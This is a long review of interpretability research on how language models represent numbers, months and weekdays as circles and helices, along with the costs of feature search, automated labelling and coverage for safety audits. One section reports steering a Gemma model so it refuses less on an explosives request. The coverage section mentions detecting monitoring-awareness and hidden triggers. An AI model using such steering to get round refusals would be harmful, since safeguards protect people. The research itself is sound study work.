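Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They work at MIT, and they used three open models of six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each interval as the number increases. In GPT-J, it showed clear peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because it fits a base-10 number system, and a straight line for overall size. This gives a fitted activation for the number $a$ of

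$$h(a)=a\,\ell+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\Big(c_T\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}+s_T\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big),$$

where $\ell$, $c_T$ and $s_T$ are directions in activation space. Each number is therefore at one position on each of four circles, and it also has a position on a line. They call this shape a generalised helix.

To add two numbers on a circle, the model would add their angles. For example, 27 + 38 works like this:

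| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 38 | Sum, less any full turns | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | It is about 65 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring answers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10. Combining a rough reading from the period-100 circle with the last digit from the period-10 circle gives 65.

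Adding angles is not the same as adding activations. If we add the two points at 252 and 288 degrees as vectors, the result points to 270 degrees, halfway between them. Getting to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, takes products of coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

So some nonlinear part of the network has to do the work, and in GPT-J this seems to be the MLPs.

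Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the activation at the first number with the helix's fitted value for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the raw score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the whole activation and 6.13 for a baseline that used principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from a formula flexible enough to fit any data. Principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably has information about numbers that the helix omits.

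They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the shape for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 heads account for about 84% of the attention heads' effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' effect. When the researchers let only about 1% of the neurons run normally and held the rest at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the neurons left running with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

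The main gap is the step that adds the angles. The researchers showed that certain MLPs receive the two numbers and produce the sum, but could not isolate this step, which they suspect uses the identity above. They guessed the algorithm from earlier work on very small networks that do addition on a clock face. The Fourier transform supplied three of the periods, and scoring the heads and neurons was largely automatic, but the researchers chose the formula and the roles each component could have. The shape for the sum explained less of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, which they attribute to Llama's different kind of MLP.

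### One adder for months, hours and numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Many of them work at Goodfire, and others at Northeastern, the Technion, Harvard and Stanford. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums.

The model represents months on a circle, but the researchers found that it uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It first treats August as 8 and calculates 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when it went past December. If the model instead moved six twelfths of a turn around the circle, going past December would be no harder than any other step.

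They located this step by training directions with distributed alignment search. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both available just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the answer was available but the starting month mostly wasn't. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. For ordinary sums, the separation before the MLP was less clear, and edits to the first or second number succeeded only about 62–64% of the time.

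If the model computes 14, that number should be usable in a different task. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. When the model had answered a month question incorrectly, copying the activation still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many errors therefore come from converting the sum back into a month.

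Copying the other way, from sums to questions about months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. This makes it less likely that the trained directions work only through hidden pathways, because separately trained directions would have to use those pathways in such similar ways that numbers could be copied correctly between tasks.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output in the layer 18 MLP lay in the directions that carry the answer. They set a threshold by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, passed it for addition. All but one of the neurons that passed for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

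The neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron in this kind of MLP takes two readings of the activation $x$ and multiplies them:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,d,$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $d$ is the direction in which the neuron writes. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting time with one vector and mainly the number of hours with the other. The multiplication could provide the products that adding angles requires, which is the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Within each group, the outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the right answer on its circle. With 18:00 plus four hours, for example, the arrow on the circle with period 10 points to 2. Two neurons indicate whether the answer is odd or even,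 and switching off just these two made neighbouring wrong answers more likely.

The researchers also tested all 28 together by setting either these neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left in this MLP | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
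| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution. However, the rest of the model was intact in both tests, and the model still answered half of the hour questions correctly without these neurons. Other components must therefore do some of the addition or be able to make up for the loss. Steering by changing positions on the circles moved the average answer to the intended number, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size, and it failed on some individual questions.

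The result also changes how we should interpret the weekday circle. The circle is present at the word for the starting day, but it appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues' edits in layer 28 therefore came after the addition, while Engels and colleagues' edits in other models changed the input. Llama appears to read the day from one circle, add using several other circles, and write the answer to a circle again, so a search that found only the seven-day circle would suggest the wrong algorithm.

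Goodfire calls this a general-purpose addition module. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, for instance to ask about deadlines or flights. But the study tested only addition in a single model, not subtraction, such as "four months before July", or questions about the time between two dates. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) has since applied the same kind of probe to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and reports that fine-tuning sharpened the existing base-10 circles.

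The search for directions was automatic, but the researchers first had to specify the variables to look for and the sum the model might compute. For weekdays, they also tried different numberings. The best fit came from numbering Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and the researchers admit that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, the evidence for weekdays is weaker than the evidence for months. They also left the conversion from 14 to February for future work, although many of the model's errors occur there.

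If many tasks share parts in this way, researchers may need to trace far fewer mechanisms than there are behaviours to explain. That would help interpretability scale, but addition is a favourable case because it is useful in so many contexts and each sum has only one right answer.

### From weights to mechanisms

In all three studies, software ranked components and tested stated hypotheses well, but people mostly had to supply the hypotheses. One way to rely less on people's guesses is to break the network's weights into simple parts without first deciding what each part should do.

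Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a method of this kind, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which a team led by researchers at Goodfire developed. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces miss, and training keeps it small. For each token, a second network gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training lowers these importances as far as possible, so only a few pieces count as necessary for any one token.

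To check the importances, VPD multiplies each piece by a number between its importance $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be partly or completely removed. Some of the multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. The output should therefore stay nearly the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary under a weaker test, but VPD would also try removing just one, which changes the score by 3.

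This requirement should protect VPD from the shattering that occurs in SAEs. A narrow SAE feature is inactive over most of a circle, but a piece of a weight matrix acts on every point that isn't perpendicular to $v_c$. If 24 pieces together rotated the circle, removing some of them would change the result at nearly every point, so all 24 would count as important almost everywhere. Two pieces are enough for the same rotation $R$, since for any perpendicular unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the plane,

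$$R=(Re_1)e_1^{\top}+(Re_2)e_2^{\top}.$$

But this works for any such pair, so the individual pieces may have no meaning, and someone still has to recognise that they belong together. Braun and colleagues provide a way to cluster the pieces but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable without it.

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The previous version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), had not been applied to a complete language model. They report that the new pieces split less than those from transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with sparse features, and are about as interpretable. VPD also found operations that several attention heads carry out together. The team used the pieces to build attribution graphs and manually rewrote the part of the model that predicts emoticons. If an edit like this works as planned,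 it is useful evidence that the team understands some of what the pieces do.

While making the graphs, the team found that damaging combinations were important for identifying the pieces that matter. They announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in a forum post, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a podcast. In the post, they say this finding casts some doubt on most other methods for finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour, and they call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Llama 3.1 8B would be a good test. It has about 120 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed, and researchers could check whether the method finds the addition module without being told to look for it.

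Another option is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a transformer with sparse weights and found that 12–31% of the weights had a single short description. Most of the weights still lack one, and this approach doesn't help with existing models of the usual form.

Even a complete list of parts would not explain how they work together. In the line-break study, researchers had the features and graph before they understood the algorithm. They made progress by writing texts with known character counts and comparing how the features responded. AI research agents could plausibly take over some of this work, and Gurnee and colleagues expect that agents and better automatic labels would speed it up. Line breaks and addition are relatively easy to check, because a program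 can calculate the right count or sum for any input. To study a concept such as scientific uncertainty, an agent would first have to find a reliable way to measure it.

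## What it costs to cover a large model

Searching every layer of a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B for shapes would take little computing. One modern GPU could probably collect the activations and train an SAE for each layer within a few days. More of the effort comes afterwards, when someone has to work out what each candidate shape represents and design a test of whether the model uses it.

### A budget for Llama 3.1 8B

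The table scales single-layer experiments to all 32 layers. The SAE settings, including the 500 million training tokens, come from Bhalla and colleagues, and the weekday steering test comes from Wurgaft and colleagues. The storage figures are based on two bytes for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation.

| Stage | One layer | All 32 layers | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing activations | 4.1 terabytes | 131 terabytes | Width, depth, tokens |
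| Training SAEs | 268 million weights | 8.6 billion weights | Width, features per layer, depth |
| Grouping features | 537 million pairs | 17 billion pairs | Square of features per layer, depth |
| Naming | 32,768 features | About a million features | Number of features, or of shapes after grouping |
| Testing by steering | 33,600 forward passes per shape | The same for each further shape | Number of shapes |

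A single pass through the model computes the activations of every layer, so collecting activations from all 32 layers takes little more computation than collecting them from one. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on one. Running 500 million tokens through Llama therefore takes about $8\times10^{18}$ operations. Training one SAE on those tokens twice takes $1.6\times10^{18}$, and training 32 takes $5.2\times10^{19}$. A GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second could do all of this in under two days.

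Real projects take more GPU time, because nobody knows the best settings in advance. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs for one layer, and repeating that for every layer would take the same GPU nearly two months.

The 32,768 features work out to eight per activation dimension. If researchers keep that ratio, doubling a model's width quadruples the weights in each SAE and the number of feature pairs, while doubling its depth only doubles the totals across layers. Searching for shapes that span several layers would be harder, because about a million features form about 550 billion pairs.

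Grouping takes about two million multiplications per token if the program skips inactive features, because only about 64 features fire on each token. It looks like the largest calculation because the Ising fit estimates a coupling for every pair of features, and without skipping any it would take about a billion multiplications per token.

A shortage of data is the more serious problem, because rare features can look mutually exclusive by chance. In 5.2 million tokens, two independent features that fire at this SAE's average rate would be expected to fire together 20 times, so only about one of the 537 million pairs would look exclusive by chance. If the features fire a tenth as often, keeping the number that low takes 100 times as much text, or 524 million tokens. That is slightly more than the whole training set, and the features that matter most in a safety audit may be rarer still.

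### The human share of the work

Nobody knows how many candidate groups a search of all 32 layers would return. Engels and colleagues' clustering of GPT-2 averaged 25 features per group. At that rate, a million features would form about 42,000 groups, and looking at each for one minute would take 700 hours. If one group in 500 were a recognisable shape, as in their searches, the search would find about 84 shapes.

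The computing for steering tests is also manageable. Seven weekdays give 42 ordered pairs of start and end points. With 50 points along each path and 16 prompts, one steering method takes

$$42\times50\times16=33{,}600$$

forward passes. At about 15 tokens per question, that is half a million tokens, or a thousandth of the text used to train the SAE. Even testing all 42,000 groups this way would take the same GPU only about ten days. The edits could be cheaper still, because they change only the last token from layer 28 onwards, and a program could save and reuse everything before that.

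Some tests need much more computation. The number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of values, so the 91 ages would give 8,190 pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues limited this by sampling at most 50 pairs per task. Their search for activations that produce a chosen path of outputs used 20 points, 16 prompts and up to 250 optimisation steps, or up to about 80,000 forward and backward passes for a single pair, compared with 800 forward passes for steering. If the effect of steering appears only in whole passages, generating 200 tokens each time would produce 6.7 million tokens per shape, which a person or another model would have to judge.

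Researchers would also have to test every ordered pair of shapes to check that moving along one has no side effects on the others. For 84 shapes, that is 6,972 pairs.

People would still have to design the tests. If it takes someone a day to work out the questions and expected answers for an unfamiliar shape, 84 shapes would take about four months of work. Test design limits the method today, and faster GPUs would not help much.

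### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Every calculation takes more compute on a larger model, but the company Goodfire has already collected activations at frontier scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers collected three billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. They used ten machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, and the job took six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken about a week on the same hardware.

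The engineers adapted SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. They ran existing text through the model instead of generating new text, so it could process many tokens in parallel. To avoid slowing the model down, they first copied each activation to spare GPU memory. Separate processes then moved it to the computer's main memory and wrote it to disk.

The difficult part for the engineers was recording the source and position of every token, because SGLang joins unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks. A search for shapes depends on these records, since people usually name a shape by reading the texts its points came from.

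The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. At the same rate, saving all layers of a 60-layer model would take about 2,000 terabytes. Researchers could save space by training SAEs as the activations arrive, but then they could not easily try a different method on the same data later.

Three billion tokens also extend the search to rarer features. If each pair of features needs 20 expected coincidences, that is enough data for features that each fire about once in 12,000 tokens, compared with about once in 5,000 for the 500 million tokens of Bhalla and colleagues.

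Goodfire's team trained an SAE on the Kimi activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as it was generated. Goodfire had also released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Neither project reported a search for shapes. Llama 3.1 8B appears to be the largest language model of known size in which anyone has reported finding shapes without labels, and Kimi has 125 times as many parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a weekday surface in Llama 3.1 70B, but they knew the weekdays beforehand. Anthropic's study of line breaks used a commercial model of undisclosed size, and people had to recognise that the features tracked a character count.

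So the engineering to begin a search in a frontier model exists, at least for one layer. It is an open question whether the shapes in such a model are as easy to group as those in Llama.

### How software names features

No team could label a million features by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. Typically, a model reads texts on which a feature fires strongly and describes what they have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline that writes and scores such labels. They tested it on SAEs of several sizes and designs for two open models.

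Scoring matters because a fluent label can be wrong. Paulo and colleagues introduced five scoring methods that cost less than the previous best one. Detection is a simple example. A second model sees the label and a shuffled mixture of texts, and guesses which ones activate the feature. If $P$ is the share of its positive guesses that are right, and $R$ the share of activating texts that it finds, the score is

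$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Another method, fuzzing, highlights some of the words in a text and tests whether the label fits those words in particular. This can expose a label that correctly describes the text's topic but not the word that activates the feature.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring instead changes a feature and measures how interpretable the effects on the output are. They found that it explains some features that other methods miss. This is presumably because some features have a clearer role in what the model writes next than in what it has just read. They also discuss pitfalls in existing scores. Heap and colleagues' results for random networks suggest another, since features of an untrained model can also score well.

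### What a label for a shape has to predict

A label for a single feature only has to let a reader predict whether the feature fires, but a label for a shape also has to name the quantity that varies along it, so that the reader can predict where a new text will fall. "Mentions of temperature" might get a perfect detection score for the temperature shape without showing that cold is at one end and heat at the other. Similarly, labels that mention spelling don't let a reader predict the order of "door", "car" and "wire" on Goodfire's curve of words that rhyme with "-ore".

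To test a label fairly, researchers could fit the shape and write its label using one set of texts. They would then calculate where new texts fall on the shape and ask a judge model to predict those positions from the label alone. If the new texts were about a frozen lake, a cool evening, a warm beach and a desert heatwave, the judge could put them in order with the label "outdoor temperature, from cold to hot", but could only guess with "mentions of temperature".

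For an open curve, rank correlation is a suitable score, since it compares the order of the predicted and measured positions and ignores stretching along the curve. For a ring, the judge can predict an angle $\hat\theta_i$ for each text. If the measured angle is $\theta_i$, the score is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i).$$

This is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. If every weekday prediction were one day off, it would be 0.62.

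The zero point and direction of a ring are arbitrary, so researchers also have to align the label with the fitted angles. The seven days of the week allow 14 alignments, and the best of these will look better than chance even if the label is useless. Researchers should therefore choose the alignment on the first set of texts and calculate $C$ on the second.

The label should also predict the effect of steering, as in Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring. If position represents temperature, moving the activation towards the hot end should make the model more likely to describe the day as hot. A label that passes the test on new texts could still fail this one, which would suggest that the model represents the quantity but doesn't use it in that context.

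### Agents that look for features and test labels

Agents could write labels, invent texts to test them, and revise the labels that fail. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, which does this for single features, and tested it mainly on SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026).

One of its two agents explains features. For each proposed label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, looks at where the label did worst, and proposes a new label. If quite different labels do equally well, it marks the feature as having more than one meaning.

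This can help a lot. For example, one feature's original label was about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in such discussions.

The agent did badly on another feature. It began with the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". One revised label covered pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and none of the revised labels in the final top five ranked above the original two. The agent sensibly marked the feature as having several meanings, but this left the feature largely unexplained.

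Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label scored higher than the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original was compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores independent, a revision would score highest 80% of the time. With Claude, each of the five labels scored highest for between 17% and 23% of the 60 features, which is close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, the original scored highest 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected from an even split.

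The revisions may still be somewhat better than the originals. If the revisions are very similar to one another, they would tend to win or lose together, and an equally good original would win more than 20% of the time. Comparing each original with only its final revision, on new texts, would give a clearer answer.

The scores themselves are also noisy and partly redundant. Detection uses only ten texts, so a judge that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Two other measures compare how strongly the feature fires on the positive and negative texts. One is the p-value of a t-test and the other is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. With $n$ texts in each group, the t-statistic is

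$$t=d\sqrt{n/2},$$

so the two measures will rank labels in almost the same order and count the same evidence twice. The fuzzing measure highlights one or two words at random and counts every "yes" from the judge as a success. A label vague enough to fit any word could therefore score well.

The second agent looks for features by comparing activations on groups of prompts. It keeps features that fire much more strongly on one group, then uses a language model to screen the results. The screening kept 0.2–4% of the initial candidates. The remaining features fired more strongly on the intended prompts for five language families, and for coding, mathematics and harmful content.

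In a safety test, the user asked the agent for a feature related to explosives. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then steered an instruction-tuned Gemma model against the direction the agent found. The model became less likely to refuse the targeted request, but it still refused an unrelated harmful request and answered harmless ones normally. This is useful evidence that the direction contributes to refusal, though they show it on only a few prompts.

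InterpAgent doesn't yet solve the problem of finding unfamiliar shapes, because its search needs prompts that someone has already sorted into groups. In the safety test, for example, the user had to think of explosives first. On a diluted temperature shape, the agent might return one feature for hot weather and another for cold without connecting them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also say that it is weaker at writing tests for abstract or context-dependent features, and that further revisions don't always improve a label.

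Writing five labels for each of about a million features, with 24 test texts per label, would take 126 million test texts. Doing the same for 42,000 groups would take about five million. Grouping could therefore make naming much less work, if the groups are real.

### What remains outside the discovered shapes

A long list of shapes can still leave out much of the model. Bhalla and colleagues searched for shapes in an SAE that explained 85.8% of the variance of Llama's activations at layer 19, so 14.2% was missing before they grouped any features. The shapes also don't cover the other 31 layers or any features that belong to no convincing shape.

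To measure coverage properly, researchers could rebuild each activation using only the shapes they have confirmed, and calculate how much variance that explains. They could then put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse its predictions become. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{shapes}}$ its loss with the rebuilt activations, and $L_0$ its loss when the activations are set to zero, the share of performance recovered is

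$$\frac{L_0-L_{\text{shapes}}}{L_0-L}.$$

This number can make the shapes look better than they are. Suppose the three losses are $L=2.0$, $L_{\text{shapes}}=2.2$ and $L_0=10$. The shapes recover 97.5% of performance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, is still 22% higher than normal. Bhalla and colleagues don't report either figure for their shapes, or how the full SAE affects Llama's predictions.

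Neither measure reveals much about rare behaviour. Suppose a concept is active on one token in a million and contributes as much variance on that token as an average activation has in total. Missing it would lower the variance explained by only 0.0001 percentage points, and the effect on average loss could be just as small. The 14.2% of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained could include 142,000 such concepts.

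Coverage matters for safety audits because finding a dangerous mechanism is much easier than showing that a model has none. For example, one well-tested shape could establish that a model tracks whether someone is monitoring it. But finding no such shape is reassuring only if the unexplained part of the model couldn't contain one.

More text reduces the uncertainty but can't remove it. If a behaviour never occurs in $N$ independent tokens, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/N$. After a search of 500 million tokens, the behaviour could still occur as often as once every 167 million tokens, or 6,000 times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day. This limit also assumes that the service receives the same kind of text as the search used. A secret trigger phrase might never appear in ordinary web text.

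Auditors can check whether their shapes account for a known dangerous behaviour by running the model on the rebuilt activations and seeing whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears while the model otherwise works normally, some of the mechanism probably lies in the part of the activations that the shapes don't capture. Auditors can't run this check for a behaviour that nobody has triggered yet.

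### Repeating the search for other layers and models

The total work also depends on how often researchers have to repeat the search for each layer. Neighbouring layers probably share many shapes, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. Engels and colleagues could reuse the weekday plane from layer 8 of Mistral in layer 6 without refitting it. But in Llama, the circle for the answer to a weekday question doesn't form at the last token until layers 22 to 25 and is still there at layer 28, so a search of layer 19 at that token would miss it. A crosscoder trained on many layers could avoid some of the duplicated work.

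Shapes may also survive further training. The refusal direction that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used came from a base model and still worked in its instruction-tuned version, and the base-10 circles in Llama remained after fine-tuning. An auditor checking a new version of a model could reasonably start with the old shapes, but would miss any shapes the new training created, which are the ones the auditor would most want to know about.

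A different model needs its own SAEs, since its activations may have a different number of dimensions and its directions need not correspond to the first model's. A shape can still have the same meaning in different models, and researchers have found weekday circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama. Looking for a known shape in another model takes little compute. Bhalla and colleagues used 99 prompts for ages, 150 for temperatures and about 4,000 for geography. A library of known shapes, each with its own prompts and steering test, could therefore reduce the work of studying every later model, though finding unfamiliar shapes would still require the full search.

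## Whether shapes are more useful than simpler units

Finding, naming and testing shapes is only worth the work if they allow something that easier methods don't. The easiest way to change what a model writes is to prompt it differently, and the easiest way to detect a property in its activations is usually to train a linear probe on labelled examples. The model's own neurons are another alternative, and they need no further training.

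### Steering and detection

Two studies from 2025 compared SAEs with simple alternatives, and the SAEs did badly in both. The first is AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford. It measures how well a method can make Google's Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. A language model gives each output 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the final score is the harmonic mean

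$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An edit that forces the concept in but ruins the text therefore earns nothing.

Averaged over two layers in each of two model sizes, prompting scored 0.894, a single direction trained separately for each concept scored 0.543, difference in means scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. It was much better than SAE features at detecting concepts in text, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.70.

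In the second study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs seemed most likely to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on SAE features did better on some individual datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best probe for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve results. Joshua Engels had earlier led the search that found the weekday circles, so the team was not hostile to the approach.

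*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that SAE benchmarks run on language models are often too noisy to distinguish SAE designs. The gap between 0.165 and 0.894 is too large for that kind of noise to explain. The paper instead tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and they gave poor probing results there too, although every true feature was a straight direction. SAEs can therefore fail at probing even when no concepts are curved.

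Neither of the 2025 studies included shapes, and the studies of shapes mostly leave out simpler methods. Wurgaft and colleagues compared manifold steering with straight-line steering, but not with prompting. A user who wants the model to answer "Wednesday" can usually get that answer with a prompt. Steering would be more useful where prompts are unreliable, for example if a model has to keep a certain level of caution whatever the user writes. Nobody has yet compared prompting with steering along a fitted shape on a task like that.

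There is also less reason to expect shapes to help with detection. A linear readout can pick out any single day on a circle, and another predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku very well. Shapes might still reduce the number of labels needed. If a search has already found a ring of months, a few labelled examples could be enough to determine its orientation, whereas an ordinary classifier needs examples of every month. The published studies of shapes don't report such a test.

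### Are single features bad at steering because they are fragments?

Goodfire expects straight steering vectors to fail where a concept's representation is curved. On that view, SAE features would be especially bad for steering because each covers only a small part of the shape.

A circle of radius 1 shows how this could happen. An activation starts at 0 degrees, and we try to move it to 120 degrees by adding the feature direction for 120 degrees. Adding it at strength 1 moves the activation to 60 degrees. Strength 4 moves it to 106 degrees, but 3.6 times as far from the centre as any natural activation. No strength reaches the target, because the old position is still part of the sum. Subtracting the old position and adding the new one reaches it exactly, without using the curve. The example therefore gives a good reason not to add one feature on its own, but a weaker reason to follow the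 shape.

AxBench gives another reason for doubt. Directions trained separately for each concept scored more than three times as high as SAE features. Both are equally straight, so straightness alone can't explain the difference. Fragmentation might explain it, since a direction trained on varied examples of a concept could cover the whole concept.

But a simpler explanation is that researchers often steer with the wrong feature because they pick features by their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that a feature labeled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that SAE steering improved two- to threefold when they chose features by their effect on the output instead of by the inputs that activate them. The features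 they chose were still single directions from an ordinary SAE.

An experiment could separate these explanations by steering the same model towards the same concepts in several ways:

| Compare | With | A gain for the second would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The feature with the best label | The feature with the best effect on the output | Researchers were choosing the wrong features |
| The best single feature | The whole group of features on the shape | Single features are fragments |
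| Straight segments through the same averages | The fitted curve | Curvature matters |
| The fitted curve | A direction trained on labels | The search misses something that labels supply |
| The best of these edits | A prompt | Steering is the wrong tool for the task |

The concepts should include some that lie along a single direction. If the group of features has as large an advantage on those as on curved concepts, the likely reason is that it has more numbers to adjust. Each method should also be used at its own best strength, chosen on separate prompts, because a strength that suits one method may ruin the text with another. If the fragment explanation is right, the group's advantage on curved concepts should grow with the number of features that share the shape.

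### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

The most impressive practical success that Goodfire links to geometry is in biology. The company says it found a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers "as a clean curve in an epigenomic model", which is a model trained on DNA and the chemical marks attached to it.

Wang and colleagues (2026) did this work with Prima Mente, the company that built the model. The model analyses fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, and a classifier based on it could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Wang and colleagues found that this classifier relied largely on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a simpler classifier from properties that people can interpret, and report that it generalized to an independent group of patients.

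Testing on a separate group is the right first check, because a classifier can easily learn a quirk of one hospital's samples. The classifier is still a long way from being a diagnostic test. Laboratories collect and store blood differently, and both steps can affect fragment lengths. Doctors would also need to know whether the signal appears early enough to be useful and whether other brain diseases produce it.

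How much geometry contributed is less clear. Fragment length is a single number, and activations that change gradually with a number will usually form a smooth curve in a PCA plot. The curve may have helped researchers notice the pattern, but a probe for fragment length could presumably have found it too, as could someone who knew the field, since cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect tumours. A fair comparison would give the same blood data to a specialist with ordinary statistical tools, or to another team with linear probes, and see whether they find the same biomarker. Without that comparison, the study is evidence that looking inside a scientific model can be worthwhile, but not that shapes are the best thing to look for.

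### The claim that most neurons are readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata argues that people can understand most single neurons directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. A neuron is a much simpler unit than a shape, and if he is right, there may be no need to train an SAE first.

The neurons here are the hidden values inside an MLP. In models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$. When $g\cdot x$ is 4 and $u\cdot x$ is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If $u\cdot x$ is −3 instead, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. These strong positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles. They can occur on quite different texts, so Cammarata counts them separately.

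In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. This doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do one thing, because a neuron's two poles can have unrelated jobs. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

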